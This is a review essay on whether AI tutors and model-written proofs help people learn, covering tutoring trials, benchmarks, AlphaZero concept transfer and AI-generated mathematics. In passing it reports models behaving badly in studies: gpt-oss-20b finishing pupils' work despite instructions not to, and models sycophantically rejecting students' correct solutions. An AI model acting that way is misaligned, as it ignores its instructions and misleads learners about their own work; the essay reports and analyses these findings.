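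Other features of the study could also hide a real advantage for stronger models. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practised GRE questions alone. If most of the gain came from an hour of practice, all models that could set sensible problems would do about equally well. GRE questions are also probably easy for most of these models, so the results may not apply to material that only the strongest can handle. Students took the second test straight after the session, so the study didn't measure whether they remember some models' explanations for longer. Handshake AI, whose platform recruited the students, funded the work.

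Slow replies may also have made some of the stronger models less effective teachers. GPT-5.5 Pro typically took 31 seconds to reply, compared with 1.9 seconds for GPT-5.4 mini. Students sent fewer messages to slower tutors (a rank correlation of −0.81 across 12 tutors). In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. The researchers adjusted for first-test scores, but quick, motivated students may both send more messages and learn more. None of these associations was statistically significant in the verbal sessions. Still, a student who waits half a minute for each reply plausibly learns less in an hour.

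Other trials with human learners don't vary the strength of the model, but they show that a lot besides strength matters. In Bastani's trial, both tutors ran on GPT-4, but only the one without hints or teachers' input detectably lowered exam scores. This is good evidence that a strong model isn't enough to make a good teacher.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) tested a Google model trained for teaching with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Students who had the model's help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for students who had only human tutors. But expert tutors checked every message and rewrote any they weren't happy with, so the result reflects the model and tutors working together. The study also didn't compare the model with a weaker one or one that hadn't been trained for teaching.

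### What raters prefer and what students learn

Many comparisons of AI tutors ask people to rate what the tutors write instead of measuring learning. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared 2,444 replies to pupils' mistakes in 296 mathematics conversations. An expert tutor and seven models replied to every mistake, and a novice tutor replied to 76. For each reply, human annotators gave up to two points each for recognising the mistake, locating it, offering guidance and making clear what to do next.

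Larger models generally scored higher, and the best came close to the expert. The novice and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, scored below average. But Mistral 7B did consistently well, as did Llama-3.1-405B, which is nearly sixty times as large. GPT-4 was good at finding mistakes but weaker at telling the pupil what to do next, where the expert had the greatest advantage. These models date from about 2023 and 2024, so the gap between the best models and the expert may have closed since.

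The results support the claim that stronger models teach better on average, at least as judged by the annotators. But each rating covers a single reply, and none of the four scores drops when a reply gives away the answer, so a reply that located the mistake and then finished the problem could score very well. The models were also more polite than the expert and pressed pupils less to check or explain their work. Across all the replies, those that pressed pupils tended to get higher ratings, and more polite ones tended to get slightly lower ratings.

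If ratings like these predicted learning, researchers could skip most of the expensive trials. Northcutt and colleagues could check this because they collected both ratings and learning data. They had 51 expert tutors make 2,028 comparisons between pairs of AI lesson plans, including the practice problems. Both plans in a pair were for the same student's first test. The experts clearly preferred Anthropic's models, particularly Opus, and also distinguished between most of the others.

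The learning gains don't show the same clear order. Some models that did poorly in the experts' comparisons still produced gains similar to those from human tutoring. This may be because the experts were judging a plan for the session, while students' gains also depended on how long they waited for replies and how much work they did. Chance could also hide a real link between the experts' comparisons and learning gains. With about 164 students per tutor, each tutor's average gain has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which may be as large as the true differences between tutors.

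Experts seem able to recognise more accurate material. Students could dispute the answers to practice problems, and they disputed fewer from the tutors whose problems the experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.71 in mathematics). They disputed about 11% of GPT-5.4 mini's mathematics answers, the highest rate of any model, though some of those disputes were probably the student's mistake. A high rating is therefore decent evidence that a tutor's materials are sound, but weak evidence that its students will learn more.

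### Tutors graded by other models

Grades from an AI model are even weaker evidence, because they also reflect the grading model's biases and the errors it misses. But they make it easy to compare many models.

In *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) had ten models write short tutorials for about 2,000 school science questions with pictures. GPT-4o acted as a simulated student, an AI model used in place of a human learner to test a teacher. It graded each tutorial from 1 to 5 but took no test afterwards.

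CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly, but its tutorials averaged only 2.30. GPT-4o answered 87% correctly, and its tutorials averaged 4.88. Liu, Wang and Zhang conclude that the ability to solve problems is necessary for good tutoring but not sufficient. The results fit the claim that it isn't sufficient, although they suspect that some models had seen the questions in training, so CogVLM2 may be a weaker solver than its score suggests. The claim that it is necessary is plausible, but it rests on only ten models, none of which solved problems poorly and still wrote highly rated tutorials.

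GPT-4o also graded its own work, and gave it the highest marks. Style probably affected the marks a good deal. Training Qwen2-VL-2B, another strong solver, on pairs of better and worse tutorials raised its average mark from 1.68 to 3.35. These models are from 2024 or earlier.

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tested 11 models that a school could run itself, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The models replied to 17 invented requests for help from pupils aged about 11 to 14, who were programming a virtual robot with drag-and-drop blocks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies, and a person reviewed the grades. The choice of grader matters a lot. In an early test, a smaller model scored one tutor's replies between 91% and 96%, while a human rater scored the same replies at 61%.

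Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for writing code, scored 52%, while two general-purpose Qwen models scored 78% and 79%. Lane and Kageler see this as expertise that doesn't carry over into teaching. That is partly right, since Qwen3-Coder wrote long, technical replies and scored 0% for conciseness. But it also scored only 53% for the accuracy of its claims about the robot, against 82% and 85% for the other two, so it handled these blocks less well than they did, however good it may be at ordinary programming languages. It also belongs to an earlier generation of Qwen, so specialisation isn't the only difference.

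Size predicted the scores poorly across model families. A model with 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 73%, below a Qwen model with 9 billion. But in both comparisons within a generation of Google's Gemma, the larger model scored higher (69% to 50% and 89% to 72%). More accurate models also tended to teach better, in that they gave hints rather than solutions. The correlation between the published scores for these two measures is about 0.6 across the 11 models, though that figure is very uncertain with so few models.

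The clearest exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scored 76% for accuracy and 6% for giving hints rather than solutions. It kept finishing the work for the pupil, despite instructions not to give the answer away. A model that is good at solving problems can therefore help pupils perform better while they have its help, yet teach them very little.

A tutor also has to keep track of what a student knows over a long session. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash up to 100 turns to teach a simulated student a topic divided into subtopics. The student made no progress on a subtopic until it had mastered the ones that subtopic depended on. The student got through the whole topic in 3% of sessions with GPT-5-mini, 23% with Gemini Flash, and 28% when subtopics were chosen at random. With only 30 sessions per model, the difference between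 Gemini Flash and random choice could be due to chance.

When the researchers told the same models what the student had mastered, both succeeded every time. The models could evidently plan a course, but they couldn't infer the student's progress from the conversation. A small program trained to choose the subtopics, paired with a much weaker language model, succeeded in about 80% of sessions. This is a useful but narrow counterexample to the idea that a strong model is enough. The simulated student followed a formula that counted successful turns, so a brilliant explanation helped her no more than a dull one. The two stronger models were also small, cheap versions from around 2025.

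### Solving a problem and judging a student's work

A student often wants to know whether her own answer is right. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, including some of the strongest available in autumn 2026, could solve engineering problems and judge students' solutions to them. The 200 problems were about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in a bridge. Because the problems have exact answers, a program could score the models against verified solutions without a rubric or an AI judge.

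Each model first solved the problems itself. It then received a correct solution from an invented student who insisted that her solution was wrong. She wrote that her friends, her professor and the textbook all had a different answer, and asked where her mistake was. The model passed only if it confirmed that her work was correct.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
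| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the second-best solver but ranked seventh at defending correct work. Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer problems but defended correct work much more often. Some failures happened because the model couldn't solve the problem, but many had other causes. On problems they had solved themselves, models rejected the student's correct solution between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the time.

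Apostolakis and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They didn't include a student who showed the same correct work and asked a neutral question, so they can't tell how much of the problem came from the student's insistence and how much from a general tendency to find fault. They also ran each model only once per problem, with different reasoning settings, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

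When the student's work did contain an error and she only asked whether it was correct, every model found the faulty step at least 90% of the time. Real homework is messier than these solutions, which were neatly typed and had a single mistake, nearly always in the first or second step. Still, the results give some support to the argument that strong models can diagnose mistakes. The two best models were almost perfect at solving the problems and at checking and defending student work, although the researchers didn't grade the models' explanations or test them on students.

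### Estimating what people find hard

A good teacher has some idea which problems a student will struggle with. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could tell how hard exam questions are for people. The questions, about 4,200 in all, came from a medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the two parts of the SAT. Data from real test-takers showed how hard each question was. The models saw each question with its correct answer, so they only had to estimate its difficulty.

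The researchers compared the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between a question's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Suppose five equations rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in difficulty for people, and a model ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The average model in the study did about that well, with a correlation of 0.28. The averages were 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for the medical exam.

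The table shows some of the models, with results averaged over the four exams. The last column averages each model's estimates over several prompts, including prompts to act as a weak, average or strong student.

| Model | Questions solved | Correlation with human difficulty | Averaged over student roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 43% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 0.35 | 0.42 |
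| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 0.34 | 0.47 |

Larger models generally estimated question difficulty better in Li and colleagues' study, although they emphasise that greater scale doesn't reliably improve the estimates. Very weak models did very badly, and the larger model did better in all five comparisons between two sizes of the same generation. The improvement seems to stop among the strongest models, where GPT-5 solved the most questions but estimated difficulty less well than GPT-4.1. Part of that gap may be noise, because averaging over roles removes much of it.

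The curse of knowledge may explain the weak correlations. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Models have little basis for guessing that people can't answer a question when nearly every model can. Telling a model to play a weak student didn't help much, because the model still correctly answered questions that a weak student would get wrong, and its accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

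The models' difficulty ratings were poor predictors of their own mistakes. Given one question it got wrong and one it got right, the average model rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did so 67% of the time.

These results don't show that the models would be bad tutors. Li and colleagues didn't ask teachers to make the same estimates, so the study doesn't show whether a correlation of 0.44 is worse than a teacher's. A tutor can also give a student a problem and see what happens, which the models in the study couldn't do. But a model that misjudges difficulty will be more likely to skip a step the student needed. The newest model in the study is from August 2025, and newer ones may do better.

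### Keeping pace with solving

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that AI tutors will teach better as models improve. One of their examples is Google's Gemini Flash, whose score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, rose from 76% to 89% between May and September 2026. Their argument assumes that models get better at teaching as they get better at solving tasks. Their experiment gives little support for this, since the most expensive model taught no better than much cheaper ones.

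Particular tutoring skills can improve faster or slower than the ability to solve problems. From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, the share of truss problems solved rose by only 3 percentage points, while the share of correct student work that the model recognized as correct rose by 28. GPT-5 solved a larger share of exam questions than GPT-4.1, but its difficulty estimates were worse. These rates of change are hard to compare because the scales differ and a model that already solves 92% of the problems has little room to improve.

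Learning also has limits that don't depend on the model. In an hour, a student can read only so many explanations and try only so many problems, and by the following week she will have forgotten some of what she learned. A model that solves twice as many research problems as its predecessor won't teach her twice as much about quadratics in that hour.

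## Can people learn something that only the machine knew?

People can probably learn some of M − H, the knowledge that a machine has and people don't, though the most direct evidence comes from only four chess players. In an experiment by Schut and colleagues, these grandmasters studied the moves of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, and then found more of its moves in new positions than they had before studying. Results in mathematics are less encouraging so far, because AI models have written proofs that pass computer checks but that experts find very hard to learn from.

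### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside its neural network. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, which the program uses to estimate who is winning and select moves to consider. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a vector v, which contains a weight for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

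They used AlphaZero's search to find these vectors. Before it moves, the program looks ahead along many possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and a worse one from the same position, then looked for weights that gave the preferred one a higher score at each step:

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's list of numbers after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse one. Many vectors meet this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest sum of absolute values. Finding it is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably, and the solution tends to be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero.

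Suppose the list had only three numbers, (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 2) in the worse one. Weights of (1, 1, 1) give scores of 6 and 4, while weights of (1, 0, 0) give 3 and 1. Both weight vectors separate the continuations by 2, but the second ignores the two numbers that are the same in both continuations. The second vector therefore fits the researchers' requirement that a concept contain no irrelevant information.

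A vector found this way has no name and may not mean anything. With so many numbers to choose from, a computer can nearly always find some combination that separates two lines of play. The researchers therefore needed a way to discard vectors that separated the lines only by chance.

### Two filters

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The pupil was a simulated student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the moves in question. The researchers collected positions where the concept's score was high, trained the student to imitate the teacher's choices in some of them, and tested it on the rest. The teachability score is

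teachability = (1/n) × Σ 1[student's top move = teacher's top move]

The sum runs over the n test positions, and the bracket equals 1 when the two networks pick the same move and 0 otherwise. If the student agrees with the teacher on 4 of 20 test positions before training and 11 afterwards, its score rises from 0.20 to 0.55. The student never trained on the test positions, so it must have learned something that carried over to them.

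This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and checked which set let them reconstruct each concept's vector more accurately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games did better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

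Both filters only approximate what the researchers wanted to know. A concept that a network can learn through thousands of numerical adjustments may be useless to a person, and people might grasp some concepts that the network couldn't. The novelty filter compares games, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use. Still, testing ideas on a network first makes sense when the human pupils are among the best players in the world and have little time.

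For each concept that remained, the researchers chose positions that showed it clearly and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's continuation as the solution.

### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles alone. In the second, the player studied puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, the player tried to solve a new set, again alone. The solutions were chess moves, so the players had to work out for themselves what the positions had in common.

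Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Player | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| Second | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| Third | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

A single player's result can prove very little. The fourth player's improvement is a difference of one puzzle. The second player gained 25 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −14 to +64. The first player's result looks the most convincing. All five of that player's correct answers were in the second set, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the player had learned nothing and the two sets were equally hard. But with four players, the chance of seeing at least one result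 like this by luck is closer to 7%.

The results are more persuasive together, since all four players improved, by an average of about 22 points. If we treat the four as a sample of top grandmasters, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about −1 to +46, so the data suggest a real gain but don't quite rule out zero.

Results for single concepts are weaker still, because each player had only four puzzles per concept in each phase. On one concept, a player solved none of the four puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards. But a player who learned nothing and always had a 25% chance of solving a puzzle would go from none right to at least two right about 8% of the time. At that rate, luck alone would produce about one such improvement among the study's 13 pairings of a player with a concept. On another concept, studying the solutions brought no improvement,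 but four puzzles are also too few to show that a player failed to learn the concept.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. By the third phase, the players had seen many of AlphaZero's solutions and probably had a better idea of the kind of answer the researchers wanted. If the solutions tended to be quiet or surprising moves, a player could score higher by distrusting the obvious move, without learning any particular concept. More world champions would be hard to find, but the same four could have served as their own controls. Each player could have studied solutions for half of the concepts and then taken a test on all of them. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been good evidence that the players learned them.

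The players also solved different puzzles before and after. This kept answers from carrying over, but with so few puzzles, one set could easily be harder than the other. If two puzzles in the third player's second set happened to be easy, they could account for that player's whole gain.

Finally, a player's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero plays better than any person, but some positions have more than one good move. A grandmaster who found a different but equally strong move would get no credit in the first phase, and might get credit in the third for having learned which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Measuring how much each chosen move worsened the player's position would show whether the grandmasters played better or only imitated AlphaZero more closely.

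In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, the PNAS version of their paper, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study "preliminary" and describe the result as a proof of concept. That seems right. The players probably learned something from AlphaZero's moves, but the study can't show whether they learned the concepts or a general feel for how the program plays. The researchers also didn't check whether the players used the ideas in later games.

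### Principles or memorised moves

Some independent evidence suggests that strong chess programs use ideas that people have no names for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

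Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. The deeper layers may instead have dropped information about who controls the centre because it is no longer needed so close to the choice of move. In that case, the network has discarded a human concept without replacing it with a better one. A filter like Schut and colleagues' teachability test would help distinguish these cases, since there is nothing to teach if the network has only discarded information.

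The same study used Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Recognition of the concepts fell by 10% to 20%, which the researchers take as a sign that the network had partly relied on familiar patterns.

A Go player who sees AlphaGo's move 37 can remember it and play it when the same arrangement of stones comes up. She may also learn a principle, such as when a stone far from the edge is worth more than it seems. Only the principle will help her when the stones are arranged differently.

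Go professionals can study with programs much stronger than they are, and records of their games exist from before and after AlphaGo. Researchers can't distinguish memory from understanding by looking only at the average quality of moves in those records. Openings repeat from game to game, so a professional who memorised a program's first thirty moves would play them very well even if she didn't know what they were for. Her moves after an opponent left the memorised sequence would be better evidence of understanding. If those moves also improved, she probably learned some principles, although better training or stronger opponents could also have helped.

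Schut and colleagues' new puzzles are a small test of this kind, but how much the test required of the players depends on how similar the new positions were to the ones they had studied.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

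OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced machine-checkable versions of "many of the proofs", written in the programming language Lean. The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), counted such code for only 127 of the papers, or about 18%. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results and promised more Lean code. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

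Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their candidate concepts before showing any to people, and kept only those that a weaker network could learn. OpenAI released whole arguments, many over 100 pages long. The Lean code helps readers decide which arguments to believe, but no comparable filter selected the ones they could learn from.

### Checking a proof without understanding it

A student can check that 1 and 5 solve x² − 6x + 5 = 0 by putting them into the equation. Both 1 − 6 + 5 and 25 − 30 + 5 equal zero. She then knows that the solutions are right, but she still doesn't know how to solve the next equation.

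Lean does something similar for whole proofs. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so a computer can check a proof that nobody has read. The check is the same whether a step contains the main idea or a routine calculation.

The most extreme example came after OpenAI's release. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states where a certain function equals zero. Knowing this would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. At ten seconds a line,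 a person reading full time would need more than 23 years to read the code.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The statement lists four conditions:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
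3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement.
4. Independent proof checkers accept the proof.

Computers can check the last three conditions, and here several programs by different people did, which makes an unnoticed bug much less likely to matter. People have to check the first, because if the formal statement were subtly wrong, the code could correctly prove something else. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026), Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, makes the same point about definitions and expects checking them to remain a human job. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement was already in Mathlib and had been examined by experts, who had to understand the question but not the proof.

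So all people have learned from Alpöge's code is that the hypothesis is true. This is useful because many papers contain results that assume it, and those results are now proven. But most mathematicians already believed it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving one should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The proof may contain either, but it is so long and rough that no one has been able to say so yet.

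According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered Claude towards certain approaches over about six weeks, but admits that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages and that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Yet he was better placed to learn from the work than almost anyone else, because he had guided it from the beginning and could ask Claude whatever he liked.

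### What readers have got out of the proofs

Most accounts by people who tried to read model-written proofs are negative. The best documented case is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, which the company announced a month before the 722 manuscripts. NPR asked several mathematicians about the 166-page paper for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). They accepted the result, mainly because of the accompanying Lean code, but had learned little from the proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans".

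Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine, or how its idea connects to other areas. A reader can confirm the result without this information, but she needs it to use the idea on another problem, because otherwise she doesn't know which few of the 166 pages to draw on.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He was working on a competing solution with Alpöge and accuses OpenAI of treating them badly, so his opinion deserves less weight. But he made a similar criticism of his own preliminary results, which he had produced with a lot of help from AI and published in a hurry. So some of the poor writing may come from rushing rather than from anything specific to AI models.

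A reader who works through the paper could spend weeks on an argument that they wrongly believe the computer checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

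There is less evidence from readers of the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the paper on a favourite problem and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This is a second-hand account of one person reading one paper.

Alexander Dunn, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, got further than the unnamed editor when he reviewed a manuscript on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) relays the university's report that Dunn believed the result was correct, although he and others were still going through the argument and its sources. A person had edited this manuscript to make it more readable, and it built on techniques that Dunn had helped to develop. Either could explain why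 he got further.

None of these accounts measures learning, since nobody tested what the readers could prove afterwards. Most of the accounts also came within weeks of a release, and readers can take much longer than that to digest a difficult proof written by a person. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that a group of mathematicians advising OpenAI described the October release as the start of a process and said people would need time to understand the work.

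People may learn little from some of the proofs, however long they study them, because the proofs may owe more to computing power than to new ideas. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and human mathematicians were already close to an answer. The proof could contain a new idea, or it could combine a very large number of known ideas in a way that nobody had the patience to try. Readers can't tell which until they understand much of it.

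### Digesting a proof

At the Stanford symposium, Tao proposed measuring the success of a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions," rather than by whether a model has generated it or a computer has verified it. He calls the work needed to reach that point "proof digestion", which includes streamlining a proof, explaining it to others and connecting it to earlier work and future directions.

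Taking questions after a talk is close to a test of unaided performance, because the speaker can't memorise answers to questions she hasn't heard. If someone asks whether the argument still works with a weaker assumption, she has to know how the argument used that assumption. A harder test, with a greater transfer distance, would be to have her use the proof's method to solve a different problem. That comes closer to what the grandmasters did when they faced new positions.

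Mathematicians have usually been able to assume that at least a proof's authors could pass Tao's test. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from AGMAI, the group advising OpenAI, describes a long-standing norm that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take responsibility for it. Authors also travel to give talks and answer questions, but when a model writes the proof, there may be nobody who can do that.

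People have begun to digest the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take just over five weeks instead of 23 years. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and someone still has to turn the computer-checkable code into an argument that people can follow. But the compression suggests that most of the original lines didn't contain ideas anyone needed to learn.

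Some mathematicians worry more about the practice they will miss. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, is quoted in The Week as saying that people struggling with a problem often find new tools and questions, while AI models "just skip to the end". The students in Bastani's trial who asked GPT-4 for answers skipped the same kind of work, although they were practising methods their teachers already knew. Working out why a 166-page proof is true is also hard mathematical work, so a mathematician who does it may regain some of the practice she lost when a model solved the problem first.

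## What makes a model's help produce more learning?

People can learn more from the same facts when a model presents those facts differently. In the clearest experiments, people learned more when an explanation left them to work out the answer, or when it compared the right answer with a mistake they were likely to make. There is weaker evidence that teaching people how to use a model helps them learn. Researchers who trained a tutor to hold back answers have tested it only on a simulated student. Nearly all the tests with people came straight after practice, so they don't measure how much anyone remembered a month later.

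### Explanations with and without the answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up in three questions, one each for a first test, practice and a final test.

During practice, a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant helped people with some of the facts. It was always right, although the researchers told people that it sometimes made mistakes. People had no AI help with the other facts. After answering, they found out whether they were right, and for some facts they also read a short explanation.

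Three experiments varied what the Meal Assistant showed. The table gives the average improvement from the first test to the final one as a share of the possible improvement, a measure much like Hake's normalised gain.

| What the Meal Assistant showed | Improvement with its help | No AI, told only right or wrong | No AI, told right or wrong with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
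| The same, but after the person's first choice | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The Meal Assistant improved people's practice answers in all three experiments. But when it recommended an answer, they learned no more than when they had no AI and were told only whether their answers were right. Making people choose before they saw the recommendation didn't help. When the Meal Assistant gave only an explanation, they learned about as much as when they read an explanation after answering on their own. A replication found the same (the paper gives its size as both 270 and 300 people).

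Gajos and Mamykina think people skim an explanation if the answer is next to it. A person who sees a recommended meal can choose it without reading that avocados are a source of fat. If she sees only the fact about avocados, she has to find the avocado and connect it to the question. This is plausible, but the researchers measured what people learned, not how carefully they read.

Each Meal Assistant design also had its own experiment, so no one was randomly assigned to one design or another. The first two experiments recruited mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, since the replication used only volunteers. The screen layout is harder to rule out. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others, so people in the third experiment may have noticed the explanation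 more.

The step people had to take for themselves was also very small. An explanation of how to complete the square leaves a student with much more to do, and she may get stuck. In the first experiment, the median participant finished the whole study, including the final test, in six minutes.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

An explanation can also fail because it doesn't address what the person got wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose from seven exercises for invented characters. One character, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates.

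A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and indoor setting. A contrastive explanation gives only the differences between pilates and resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

To write these explanations, the researchers needed to predict the mistake. They fitted one set of weights to an exercise expert's choices and another to the choices of ordinary people. The second set predicts which wrong exercise people are likely to pick. The system then compares the two exercises on each feature, using the expert's weights:

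contrast = weight × fit of pilates − weight × fit of resistance training

If flexibility has a weight of 2, pilates a fit of 1 and resistance training a fit of 0, the contrast for flexibility is 2. Both exercises suit someone who likes being indoors, so the contrast for that feature is 0 and the explanation omits it. GPT-4 turned the remaining features into sentences.

Everyone answered five questions alone, practised on 14 more, then answered another five alone. After adjustment for the first test, people who had practised without AI got 32% right on the second, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 47% for those who had seen contrastive ones. The 8-point gap between the two kinds of explanation is less than half a question out of five, with an effect size of 0.35 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.60).

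Another group saw the recommended exercise compared with a randomly chosen alternative, and scored 41%. This suggests that predicting the mistake matters, though the gap between 41% and 47% could be due to chance. A further group chose an exercise first, and the AI then compared its recommendation with their choice. They scored 43%, which wasn't reliably different from any of the other AI groups. One reason may be that people who had chosen the recommended exercise saw a one-sided explanation, since there was no second exercise to compare it with.

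The comparisons with the no-AI group are less trustworthy, because the researchers excluded people who got less than 20% right from the AI groups but not from the no-AI group. That could make all four AI groups look better than they should. It is less of a problem for the comparison between the kinds of explanation, since the same rule applied to both.

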